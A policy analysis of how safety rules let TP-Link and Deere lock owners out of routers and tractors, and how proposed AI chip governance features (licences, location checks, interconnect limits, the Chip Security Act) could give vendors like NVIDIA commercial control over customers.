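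## Have rules made for the public's protection been used to lock owners out?

Rules made for the public's protection have been used to lock owners out at least twice in the United States. A 2014 radio rule led the router maker TP-Link to block all firmware except its own. The tractor maker John Deere cited emissions law as one of its reasons for keeping repair software from farmers. Both rules had a genuine public purpose, but the locks covered much more than that purpose required. Similar emissions rules for cars and highway trucks seem to have caused less trouble, perhaps because they also require manufacturers to help people with repairs.

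### A radio rule that locked whole routers

A Wi-Fi router's firmware sets the frequency and power of its radio transmitter. An owner who changes those settings can interfere with other users of the same frequencies, such as weather radar near airports. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, let Wi-Fi devices use more power and work outdoors in one part of the 5 GHz range. According to the Federal Register (2014), the FCC also took steps to protect existing users from interference.

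The FCC's security requirements made router makers ensure that "third parties are not able to reprogram the device" to operate outside the limits the agency had approved, as Channel Futures' *FCC Rules Endanger Open Source Wireless Router Firmware* reports. Read literally, this covers only the radio, so an owner could still replace the software that runs the firewall or divides the connection among users.

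The FCC's guidance, published in March 2015, went further than its rule. It listed security questions for makers seeking approval for a device, including one about protection from "'flashing' and the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT", according to Allen, in *FCC Speaks Out Regarding Router Hacking Laws*. Flashing means replacing a device's firmware, and DD-WRT is free firmware that people install for extra features or better security. A maker could reasonably conclude that the FCC might not approve a router that accepted DD-WRT.

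Later in 2015 the FCC said it had not meant this. In a statement in the Benton Institute's *Securing RF Devices Amid Changing Technology*, it explained that its rules did not require makers to block other firmware or choose any particular security design. It also conceded that the question about DD-WRT had caused "a fair bit of confusion".

A maker could comply by protecting only the settings that control the radio, or by making the router reject any firmware but its own. The second is usually cheaper, because the processor and the radio share a single chip in nearly every router. Separating the two takes extra engineering, and the maker then has to convince the FCC that the separation is secure. Still, the router maker Asus said it would keep supporting people who modify its products, as Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016) reports.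 A critic quoted in Techdirt's *No, The FCC Is Not (Intentionally) Trying To Kill Third-Party Wi-Fi Router* therefore went too far in arguing that, because of the shared chip, a ban on modifying one part inevitably bans modifying the other.

TP-Link chose a full lock to meet the 5 GHz rule, issuing updates that "precluded customer installation of third-party software," according to the settlement quoted in Lunarsoft's *FCC forces TP-Link to support open source firmware on routers*.

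The FCC penalised TP-Link because some of its routers had a country setting that let owners exceed the American power limit by picking another country. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty* (2016) places the violation in the 5 GHz range, but an FCC spokesperson said it concerned the older 2.4 GHz range. In either case, TP-Link had supplied the setting itself, so a lock against other people's firmware would not have prevented the violation. Similarly, NVIDIA's handshake did not stop NVIDIA from releasing a driver without the mining limit.

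In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 and to work with open-source programmers and chip makers so that customers could install other firmware, such as DD-WRT. It also had to look for ways to secure the radio while leaving the rest of the router open. The EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed the agreement for fixing an unintended consequence of the FCC's own policy. TP-Link promised only to cooperate and investigate, so the agreement did not guarantee that any particular router would accept DD-WRT.

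### How emissions rules came to stop tractors

Many modern diesel engines clean their exhaust with selective catalytic reduction, which uses a fluid to break down nitrogen oxides. Operators could save money by running the engine without the fluid. To prevent this, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had makers design engines that lose power when the system runs dry or develops a fault. The industry calls this inducement, and at its final stage a tractor can typically only idle.

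A tractor may stay in this state even after someone fixes the fault. *Deere & Company's Request for Review and Guidance* (2025) explains that some faults clear only when the exhaust is hot, and an idling engine may never get hot enough. Someone then has to reset the engine with a software tool. Deere did not offer the public any tool that could do this.

Deere had some support for that policy in the EPA's guidance, which its letter quotes:

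- In 2010 the EPA and California's air regulator told makers that using a generic scan tool to clear an inducement was "not acceptable". A generic scan tool is one that works with many makers' engines.
- In 2011 the EPA noted that makers were improving their software so that tools available to the general public could not reset inducements.
- In 2014 the EPA said that the final stage should leave a machine unable to do its work, so that service became "absolutely necessary". It would probably not approve engines from the 2016 model year onward that could restart at full power after reaching that stage.

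The Clean Air Act forbids people to disable emission controls, but it makes an exception for repairs that leave the controls working properly.

### What else Deere withheld

Deere kept much more from owners than the emissions reset. A large tractor or combine harvester can have more than 20 small computers, called controllers. A replacement controller won't work until someone installs Deere's software on it, which is a form of parts pairing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce American competition law, says in its *Complaint* (2025) that only Deere's authorised dealers could get the tool that did this. Farmers could pay $3,160 a year for a weaker tool, which could not install software on controllers or open Deere's library of known faults and solutions.

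The FTC noted that even the dealers' tool did not let a technician alter Deere's code or see its source. A farmer could have used that function to reinstall the approved software, but not to write a version that polluted more. Emissions law is therefore a weak reason for withholding the function.

Deere had a strong commercial reason to keep repairs with its dealers. They charged $130 to $200 an hour, almost always much more than independent repairers, and used Deere parts for nearly every repair. Independent repairers and farmers more often bought cheaper generic parts. The FTC alleged that Deere steered repairs to its dealers to sell more parts, and that it cited environmental compliance to fight state repair bills. The public complaint redacts what Deere's staff and dealers wrote about this, so outsiders cannot judge how damaging it was. The FTC also said that Deere enabled owners in other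 countries to make repairs.

Farmers could not easily have allowed for these costs when choosing a tractor. A Deere witness said the company kept no list of which fault codes an owner could resolve without a dealer. Compiling one would have taken 16 hours of engineers' time for each model, in addition to other work. This supports the Supreme Court's reasoning in the Kodak case that buyers may be unable to work out what a machine will cost over its life.

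According to Northern Ag Network, Deere also told customers that some of its manuals might lack a required statement that any repair shop or person the owner chooses may repair emission controls.

### Deere's defence

The FTC, Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere in January 2025, and three more states joined later. Deere called the suit baseless. It said the FTC had filed on the eve of a change in administration and had ignored the company's progress on self-repair, including tools already announced for later that year. In a statement reported in DTN's *John Deere Fires Back at FTC Lawsuit* (2025), Deere accused the FTC of "flagrant misrepresentations of the facts" and of punishing innovation. *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026) reports that Deere also argued it could not monopolise repair services because it did not provide them directly.

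That last argument is weaker than it sounds. Most Deere dealers are separate businesses, but Deere chose who got the tool and earned money from the parts dealers fitted. In June 2025 Judge Iain Johnston refused to decide the case in Deere's favour before trial, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right-to-Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*. He considered only whether the FTC had described a valid claim and did not decide whether the claim was true.

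### The EPA says the law never barred repair

Six days before that ruling, Deere asked the EPA to let it give farmers and independent repairers the emissions reset. The EPA replied to manufacturers in January 2026 with its *Clarification Regarding the Practice of Temporarily Disabling Aspects of an Emission Control*, which said that the Clean Air Act allows anyone to disable an emission control temporarily if a repair requires it, and does not restrict the necessary tools to dealers.

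The EPA also described how a maker could prevent abuse of the reset. It should last only as long as the repair takes and then end automatically. If the fault is still there, the engine should go back to reduced power. This would let a farmer finish a repair but not run the tractor permanently without its emission controls.

The EPA and the industry disagree about whether this was a change of policy. The EPA said it was reaffirming its existing position, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said in an EPA press release (2026) that makers had "wrongly used the Clean Air Act to monopolize the repair markets". Deere says the EPA updated its earlier guidance. Equipment Dealer Magazine (2026), a trade publication, argues that makers based their reading on years of signals from regulators. *Nothing's Changed with EPA Guidance on R2R Emissions Controls*, by the leaders of a dealers' association in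 Farm Equipment, says the letter confirmed what the industry had always held, that farmers may repair their machines but not modify them.

Deere has the stronger argument about the reset. The law already had an exception for repair, but the EPA had told manufacturers in 2010 that generic reset tools were unacceptable, so it is hard to see how the agency could be reaffirming a policy. But none of the guidance Deere quoted would explain why it withheld repair instructions or software for replacement controllers. Deere also waited until almost five months after the FTC sued to ask for approval, although most of that guidance was over a decade old.

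The lock may even have made pollution worse. The EPA says many farmers chose older equipment without modern emission controls because they could fix it themselves. It gives no figures, but the incentive is plausible.

### The settlement with the FTC

Deere settled with the FTC and the states on 8 July 2026, without admitting or denying the allegations. For ten years it must offer owners and independent repairers the same repair resources as its dealers, on fair and reasonable terms. According to the FTC, these include the ability to pair new electronic parts and restart a machine after an emissions shutdown. Deere must release any new repair tool to owners once more than half of its American dealers have it, and must instruct dealers not to retaliate against customers who use the tools. It will also pay the states $1 million towards their costs.

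The order gains legal force only when Judge Johnston signs it. The FTC still listed the case as pending in late July, and the judge is not known to have signed it since. But under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. It had to provide most functions immediately and several others, including repairs without an internet connection, by 31 December 2026.

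The order does not require Deere to do anything inconsistent with government regulations or guidance. The EPA's 2026 letter is only guidance, without the force of law. If the EPA returned to its 2010 position, Deere could argue that it no longer had to provide the emissions reset.

Repair campaigners still regard the order as a clear improvement on Deere's earlier voluntary promises. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports that those promises had few or no means of enforcement. Deere had also agreed in April to pay $99 million to settle a separate class action by farmers. Lawyers in that case estimated that farmers would recover 26% to 53% of what Deere's dealers had overcharged them.

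Access to the tools has not yet changed much in practice. Deere's newer tool for owners, Pro Service, had only about a thousand daily users a year after its launch, according to a Wired article quoted in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026). The daily count understates how many farmers have the tool, since they need it only when something breaks. Wired also found that Deere struggled to make customers aware of it.

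### The same controls in cars and trucks

Cars and highway trucks also have emission controls that owners may not disable, and many diesel trucks lose power much as tractors do. But for these vehicles, the Clean Air Act requires makers to provide "any and all information" needed to diagnose and repair those controls. According to EPA's *Freedom to Fix*, makers must share diagnostic data, training materials and the information needed to reprogram parts, and must offer their own specialised tools for sale.

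In 2023 the EPA went further for heavy highway vehicles. Its new rule required makers to let a generic scan tool end an inducement after a successful repair, so that owners outside commercial garages could finish without delay. Its guidance had until then opposed such tools for both trucks and tractors. Yet the FTC alleges in its complaint that truck makers enabled repairs by owners and independent shops without undue risk of breaking environmental law. If that is right, the guidance did not force Deere to reserve its full repair tool for dealers.

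The control has stayed fairly close to its purpose in these vehicles, though not perfectly. In July 2026 the EPA issued guidance reaffirming the rights of independent repair shops, which suggests some still had difficulty. The 2023 rule was designed for engines from the 2027 model year, so it is too early to say how well generic reset tools work.

### Why the results differed

| | Wi-Fi routers | Farm machinery | Cars and highway trucks |
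|---|---|---|---|
| What the law restricted | Changes to radio settings | Disabling emission controls, except for repair | Disabling emission controls, except for repair |
| Did it require access for owners? | No | Not to the full repair tool | Yes, for emissions repairs |
| What guidance told makers | Explain how you block other firmware | Keep reset tools from the public | The same until 2023 |
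| What makers could gain from a wider lock | Lower engineering costs | Parts sales and work for dealers | Parts sales and work for dealers |
| Who corrected it | The FCC, after 17 months | The FTC and EPA, after more than ten years | The EPA, on reset tools |

Writing a rule narrowly did not by itself protect owners. The router rule covered only the radio, and the Clean Air Act has an exception for repair, but guidance about what officials would approve still led makers to lock owners out. Locking more is the safer choice for a maker, because a product with too few locks may be barred from sale, while excessive locking usually carries no risk. Congress avoided this imbalance with the copy-protection signal in video recorders, because a company that uses the signal where the law forbids it can owe damages.

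The problem probably lasted longer when the maker profited from the lock. TP-Link is not known to have gained anything from its lock except saved engineering work, so the company had little reason to defend it. Deere and its dealers made money from theirs, and Deere kept the full tool from farmers despite a Colorado repair law and years of complaints.

The FCC also happened to have leverage over TP-Link. Its rule did not forbid a total lock, but TP-Link had separately broken the power limits and agreed to support other firmware to avoid further penalties. A maker that had obeyed the power limits could have kept the same lock. With tractors, the EPA did not revisit its guidance until Deere asked, and by then a competition agency was already suing Deere.

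Trucks and tractors are the closest comparison because they share a regulator, a technology and much of the same law. One obvious difference is the duty to share repair information, but there are others. Some truck buyers run large fleets and can bargain with makers in a way a single farm cannot, and Deere dominates its market more than any truck maker dominates its own.

### How common is this?

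Nobody knows how often a mandated control turns into a wider lock, because the known cases are not a fair sample. Reporters cover controls that lead to lawsuits and angry customers, but rarely those that are used only as intended. Suppose regulators require 100 controls and five turn into wider locks. If journalists write about four of those five and one of the other 95, 80% of the published cases will involve a wider lock, although the true rate is 5%.

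Some cases probably also go unnoticed. TP-Link locked out hobbyists and programmers, who knew at once what had happened, but a farmer whose tractor will only idle may not know whether the cause is a broken part, a legal requirement or Deere's choice about who gets the reset tool. To estimate reliably how common these cases are, someone would have to list every control that a regulator has imposed in some field and check what became of each, and no such survey is known.

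## What could AI chip governance features let a vendor do that it cannot do now?

Several of the features proposed for governing AI chips would add little to what a dominant vendor can already do. NVIDIA decides which firmware its chips will run, who can buy them and on what terms. But it has no known way to stop an ordinary data center chip that someone has bought and installed, as long as the owner keeps using the same software. An operating licence, which the chip would need to keep running, would give NVIDIA a way to do this.

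### What a vendor can already do

NVIDIA's data center chips run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so the company can change how they behave by releasing a new version, although the owner has to install it. NVIDIA's driver licence limits what owners may do with the software, and its virtual GPU software slows down without a current licence. NVIDIA can also revoke the certificates a chip uses for remote attestation. The chip would still compute, but a cloud customer who checked it would no longer have proof that it was genuine.

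The H100 also has counters that track its operations, memory use, power use and data exchange with other chips, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A vendor could use these to measure how heavily a customer uses the chips. But the counters are designed for finding faults, so they have little protection against an owner who wants to falsify their readings.

The shortage of AI chips gives NVIDIA power that doesn't depend on technology. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that NVIDIA asks neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips and rent them out, for lists of their customers and how much computing each one needs before it allocates chips to them. NVIDIA can also reportedly take chips back if the data center meant for them falls behind schedule. NVIDIA declined to comment and has not published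 these terms. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, NVIDIA has also told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

NVIDIA has a public reason to ask who uses its chips, because since 19 November 2026 overseas data centers have needed a US licence to supply more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. But a list of a cloud company's customers and their needs would also help NVIDIA work out how much that company could afford to pay.

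On 30 November NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software, to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 data center chips. It uses data from the servers and message travel times to check whether the chips are in authorised places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts.

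These companies will therefore have to run the software if they want to keep doing business with NVIDIA on normal terms. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had already described monitoring as a condition of official partner status. The new requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, so other customers may still have a choice. It is less clear who controls the software once it is running, and whether a cloud company can limit what the software sends to NVIDIA. Nothing suggests that a chip needs Fleet Intelligence to compute, so NVIDIA would probably have to punish a refusal by withholding future chips or support. But NVIDIA set the requirement itself and could extend it to more customers without a new law or a new chip.

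### Location verification

Some proposals would have the chip itself help to prove where it is. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance *d* from the server must satisfy

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and *t* is the time for the round trip. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Slow equipment along the route can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

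Such delays limit the method's precision. In optical fiber, where signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, an extra third of a millisecond adds about 20 miles to the estimate. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, considers 20 miles the best achievable accuracy, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A vendor could tell a chip in Singapore from one in Shanghai, but not always from one just across the strait in Malaysia. That would be enough to enforce different prices on different continents, but not to detect a sale to a nearby data center.

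The chip signs its answer to the landmark servers with a key that the vendor certifies. Whoever runs those servers decides which locations are acceptable and can change the list without modifying the chip. An owner can refuse to answer by disconnecting the chip from the servers, and the chip will keep working normally unless its firmware is designed to shut it down without proof of location. Researchers call this stricter version region locking.

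Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, rated how close 20 governance mechanisms are to use, on a four-level scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari rates location checks in software as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no basic research. Versions built into hardware to resist tampering are rated "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that the software version would cost less than $1 million over several years, with a few dozen landmark servers.

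In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, publicly called the tracking that Congress was considering "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the tracking bill, said NVIDIA's staff had privately told him they could do it. NVIDIA did not confirm this, but its decision to use a similar check in Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account.

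### Operating licences

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, proposes a security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware was out of date or if a licence required by the rules had expired. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licence key, which CNAS compares to the keys that unlock commercial software.

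James Petrie, a researcher on hardware security, has designed circuits for such a licence. As Ansari describes the design, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip would each guard some logic that the chip needs. It would work roughly like this:

1. Each block holds a usage allowance, which falls as the chip computes.
2. The block generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the licence issuer.
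3. The issuer signs a licence containing that number. The number is new each time, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into the chip. If the signature is valid, the block renews the allowance.
5. If the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off the logic it guards, and the chip stops working properly.

Each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. This suggests that the blocks would take up little chip area.

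Because the public key is permanent, whoever holds the matching private key keeps the power to grant or refuse licences for the chip's whole life. If the vendor holds the private key, a government could later order it to follow a regulator's decisions, but could not change the chip to give that power to someone else. The key holder could also change its conditions at each renewal, for example by asking for proof of location or a fee. An owner who refused would lose the use of the chip once the allowance ran out.

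Putting a regulator in charge of licences would not necessarily stop the vendor from adding its own lock. If the vendor still signed the firmware, it could write a version that required a licence from the vendor as well as the regulator's.

Ansari thinks engineers could build a basic version of remote disablement in the near term, using the security features of existing chips. A version that could withstand a hostile government with physical access to the chip requires R&D. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could develop adequate security in 18 months to four years. According to Ansari, it would then take about four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative, because many countries would refuse to depend on a switch that another country controls.

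### Licences added by a firmware update

A vendor could add a simpler licence without redesigning the chip. The research organisation RAND calls its version offline licensing in a report that Ansari discusses. When the licence expired, the chip would fall to 1% of its normal computing performance, so a one-day job would take more than three months. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, but Intel's licences unlocked extra features, and a server without one still did its ordinary work at full speed.

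CNAS suggests using firmware updates to put early licences on chips exported to places where smuggling is a particular risk. These licences would be tied to the terms of the export licence.

NVIDIA would have to write and sign the update for its current chips even if a government agency issued the licences. It could change the conditions in a later update, on its own initiative or because the agency told it to. An owner whose chip already works could refuse the first update and keep using the chip as before. NVIDIA would therefore need to install the licence before shipping the chip, or give owners a strong reason to accept it.

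Ansari classes offline licensing under hardware off-switches, which require R&D. Licensing firmware alone should be much easier to develop than a secure off-switch, but would also be easier to defeat. CNAS warns that most of today's security features were not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware.

### Limits on linking chips

Training a large AI model takes many chips that constantly exchange data. One proposal, raised in a request for comments from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, would let chips communicate at full speed only within an approved group, called a pod. Chips could exchange less than 1 gigabyte a second with anything outside their pod. At that speed, copying the 80 gigabytes in an H100's memory to another pod would take at least 80 seconds. In RAND's version, called Fixed Set, each chip would have fast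 links only to specific chips approved in advance.

Someone would have to keep a list of the approved chips in each pod and update it when a chip failed. If the vendor did this, an owner who replaced a broken chip with a second-hand one of the same model would need the vendor's permission to get full speed, which would be a form of parts pairing. The vendor could also leave a rival's chips off the list, or charge more for larger pods. The owner could refuse to join a pod, but would then have to accept slow links.

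NVIDIA already sells some cards without NVLink, so customers who need it have to buy a more expensive product. That difference is fixed at purchase, whereas an approved list could change later.

Ansari considers limits built into chips speculative, but considers limits on a cluster's size that rely on outside equipment near-term. Nobody has worked out what connection speed would prevent the training of the most advanced models without hindering other large computing jobs. Developers are also learning to train models over slow connections. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) using chips on different continents that communicated at ordinary internet speeds.

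This objection is serious if the limits are meant as a security measure, but less so if they are used as a commercial lock. A government trying to stop a rival state's project needs a limit that the rival cannot get around at reasonable cost, while a vendor only needs the workaround to cost more than its fee. Some governance features could therefore be too weak for their official purpose and still work well for setting prices.

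### Workload detection

A vendor or cloud company can try to infer what customers are doing from how their chips behave. According to Ansari, classifiers using measurements such as power consumption, network traffic and memory use have identified cooperative users' AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on users who disguise their work, and they do less well when a customer spreads training across several cloud companies.

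Even a classifier that is 95% accurate could lead to many wrong charges if a vendor used it to set a higher price for AI training. Suppose a data center runs 1,000 jobs, 100 of which are training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will correctly flag 95 training jobs but also flag 45 others by mistake, so about a third of the jobs charged at the training price will not be training.

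A cloud company can detect workloads by running a classifier on data it already collects, which requires no signed code. If the detector is in the firmware or driver, as NVIDIA's mining limiter was, the vendor signs it and can change what it detects. Owners can decline an update that adds a detector, or try to disguise their workloads. Ansari considers workload detection deployable now if users cooperate, and in the near term if they don't.

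A secure meter on the chip could let a vendor charge for each trillion calculations, much as Intel On Demand charged some customers for the time a feature was switched on. Counting a chip's operations would be simpler for billing than guessing their purpose. But Ansari says secure metering on the chip still requires R&D, because owners could tamper with today's counters.

### Guarantee processors in sealed enclosures

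The most ambitious design combines several of these functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside, so it could inspect all data and instructions going in and out. It could enforce rules and prove claims about the chip's work, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing the model.

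If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate system would erase the secret keys inside. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this system apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The design leaves open who sets the rules. It could be the chip's owner, a group of governments acting together, or someone in between. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that everyone affected can check it, but that would not by itself let an owner change the rules.

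To keep the rules and security fixes current, the guarantee processor could require regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and block the chip if the owner missed one. At that interval, an owner could refuse a new rule for at most three months before losing the use of the chip. Whoever controlled the updates could also change the interval.

Two other parts of the design could create lock-in if a vendor controlled the rules. The guarantee processor could encrypt a trained model before it left the chip, so that only certain approved devices could run it. This would help protect the model from theft, but a vendor could also use it to keep customers from moving their own models to a rival's chips. The enclosure would also hold the chip's memory and other components, so an independent repairer who opened it to replace a faulty part might set off the same response as a thief would.

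Ansari rates the design as requiring R&D. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say early versions may have to compromise on security and on the complexity of their rules. It is also unclear how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through the guarantee processor.

### Possible commercial uses

| Feature | What a vendor could use it for | Would it add to the vendor's present powers? |
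|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Charging by region; spotting resale abroad | Little, unless the chip stops without proof of location |
| Operating licence in hardware | Blocking resale; ending a chip's use by expiry; charging for use | Yes, it could stop a chip that now runs indefinitely |
| Licence by firmware update | The same | Partly; vendors can already sign such firmware, but owners can refuse it on working chips |
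| Limits on linking chips | Excluding rival or second-hand chips; charging by cluster size | Yes, if the vendor can change the limits after sale |
| Workload detection | Charging by type of work | Little; the mining limiter already detected one type |
| Guarantee processor and enclosure | All of the above; keeping models on approved chips | Yes, if the vendor sets the rules |

An operating licence would give the vendor more power over resale than it has now. If a company sells used AI chips today, the vendor can refuse to support the buyer, but the chips still run on their existing firmware. If the chips needed an operating licence, the vendor could refuse to renew it for the buyer, and the chips would soon be worthless. The vendor might do this because used chips compete with its new ones.

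Ending support would also have a much greater effect than it does now. When Intel closed its On Demand scheme, customers could no longer unlock new features, but their servers kept running. If a vendor stopped issuing operating licences for an old chip, every chip of that type would stop working once its last licence ran out. The same would happen if the vendor went out of business and nobody else had the key needed to issue licences.

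### Why tamper resistance and compulsory renewal matter

Today's locks do not have to withstand much physical attack, because breaking one rarely puts the hardware at risk. Miners could try one unlocking tool after another on the same graphics card. An enclosure that destroyed the chip when opened would make such attempts expensive. If the chip cost $27,000 and each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of destroying it, an attempt would cost the owner $2,700 on average, far more than the $500 that would have protected the damaged chip in the earlier example.

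Compulsory renewal would remove the owner's simplest defence against new restrictions, which is to refuse software updates. Owners of older graphics cards could have avoided the mining limiter by keeping their old drivers. If those cards had needed a new licence every three months, NVIDIA could have imposed the limit on all of them in that time.

Licence renewal would also let the vendor raise its price after the sale. Suppose a chip has three good years left, and a rival's chip that would last as long costs $27,000. Leaving aside the cost of converting software, any licence fee below $9,000 a year would be cheaper for the owner than replacing the chip. At present, the vendor cannot charge the owner of an ordinary chip to keep it running. A contract that fixed the renewal price in advance would prevent the increase, but only if the buyer thought to ask for one and had enough bargaining power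 to get it.

CNAS points out that nobody has to use these features as soon as vendors build them into chips. It regards this as an advantage because governments could respond quickly to new threats. But customers could also buy chips with a dormant licence system before anyone had decided what the licences would require.

### The Chip Security Act

Legal backing would strengthen even a weak feature, because owners who removed it could face government penalties as well as a lawsuit from the vendor. The US bill closest to providing this backing is the Chip Security Act, which is meant to catch smuggling of exported AI chips. As of 5 December 2026, it was close to becoming law.

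Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to the page *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. By July lawmakers were moving to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. House and Senate leaders later agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law if it stays in the final text.

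That text may differ from the version that Huizenga offered as an amendment in June, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Under the June version, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data center AI chips, to show whether anyone had diverted them to a forbidden country. It could choose from several kinds:

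- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- regular confirmation from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- location checks using landmark servers and secure software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce thinks would show reliably that the chips have not gone astray

The act would not apply to chips in the United States, or to chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers. It would therefore affect American owners only if vendors put the same features on every chip, which might be cheaper than making two versions.

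The June text does not forbid kill switches. It says only that the act is not to be interpreted as directing Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The same list preserves Commerce's other powers under export law, and nothing in the text stops a vendor from adding a kill switch on its own.

An earlier version of the bill apparently went further. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which criticises the bill, says this version would have had Commerce assess ways to check a chip's workload, slow the chip down or switch it off. The June version drops those examples but would still require Commerce, two years after the act became law, to study stronger protections, including any method it considered appropriate for preventing "unauthorized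 use". Commerce could then require the ones it chose.

Other provisions could restrict owners without a kill switch. An American company that vouches for the chips would have to certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of them, including their operation, their disposal and any repairs that it does or directly supervises. That could make it harder to resell a chip. The text does not forbid independent repair, but a company might avoid it for fear of losing that control. Commerce could also require reports of attempts to disable or bypass a security mechanism, so an owner who replaced the firmware for innocent reasons might be suspected of smuggling. Violating the act would count as violating American export-control law.

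Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and require vendors to supply the information. NVIDIA would then have a legal reason to collect details it now gets through its bargaining power. The June text requires Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops stronger requirements, but does not limit vendors' own use of the information. A vendor could use the same location check to catch smugglers and to find customers who bought chips at a regional discount and resold them elsewhere.

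## Would vendors use governance features to control customers, and what would stop them?

A vendor that controlled the operating licences for its AI chips would probably use them for commercial advantage, at least against customers who could not easily switch to another vendor. No vendor has yet had the chance, so the evidence is indirect and comes from how manufacturers have used other locks and what a vendor would gain or lose.

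### The argument that they would

Vipra bases the argument partly on function creep, as when police forces adopt facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. Vipra adds that supporters of chip controls want temporary licences that would let the hardware maker or someone else decide how customers use their chips. The locks on digital films and music tied customers to particular sellers and concentrated those markets. Vipra expects similar controls to hurt new competitors in a market as concentrated as AI chips.

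Vipra also thinks the controls would fail at their official purpose, because the targeted countries would respond by building their own chip industries. But governments and companies would keep their new power over hardware.

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) reviewed proposals in which a chip would check a signed licence before running a job and then report its usage to whoever granted the licence. Rohlf calls this conceptually very similar to digital rights management (DRM), the locks used on films, music and games, and notes that Intel had already tried selling hardware features it could enable remotely. This supports Vipra's view of what the technology could do, but it isn't evidence of whether vendors would want to do it.

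For commercial misuse to be a serious danger, four things have to be true:

1. The feature lets the vendor stop, slow or measure a customer's chips.
2. The vendor would earn more by using it that way.
3. The law protects the lock, or at least does not forbid the commercial use.
4. Competition is too weak for customers to leave.

### Could the vendor do it, and would it pay?

The first condition depends on the feature. A location check gives the vendor information, while an operating licence lets it stop the chip.

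A licence could bind paying customers even if it failed to stop smugglers. Rohlf points out that if every chip has the same software flaw, an attacker who finds it can bypass the control on all of them. If finding such a flaw cost $5 million, that would be $50 per chip for a state with 100,000 smuggled chips, but $78,125 per chip for a university with 64, almost three times the price of an H200. Miners avoided this expense by sharing unlocking tools, but American law may forbid people to supply such tools for an AI chip.

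NVIDIA's past conduct suggests it would see the commercial value of governance features. Its mining limiter, data center clause and virtual GPU licences all let it charge more for some uses than for others. But it applied the limiter to new cards and the clause to new drivers. Charging customers to keep running chips they already own would be riskier, because they might buy their next chips from someone else.

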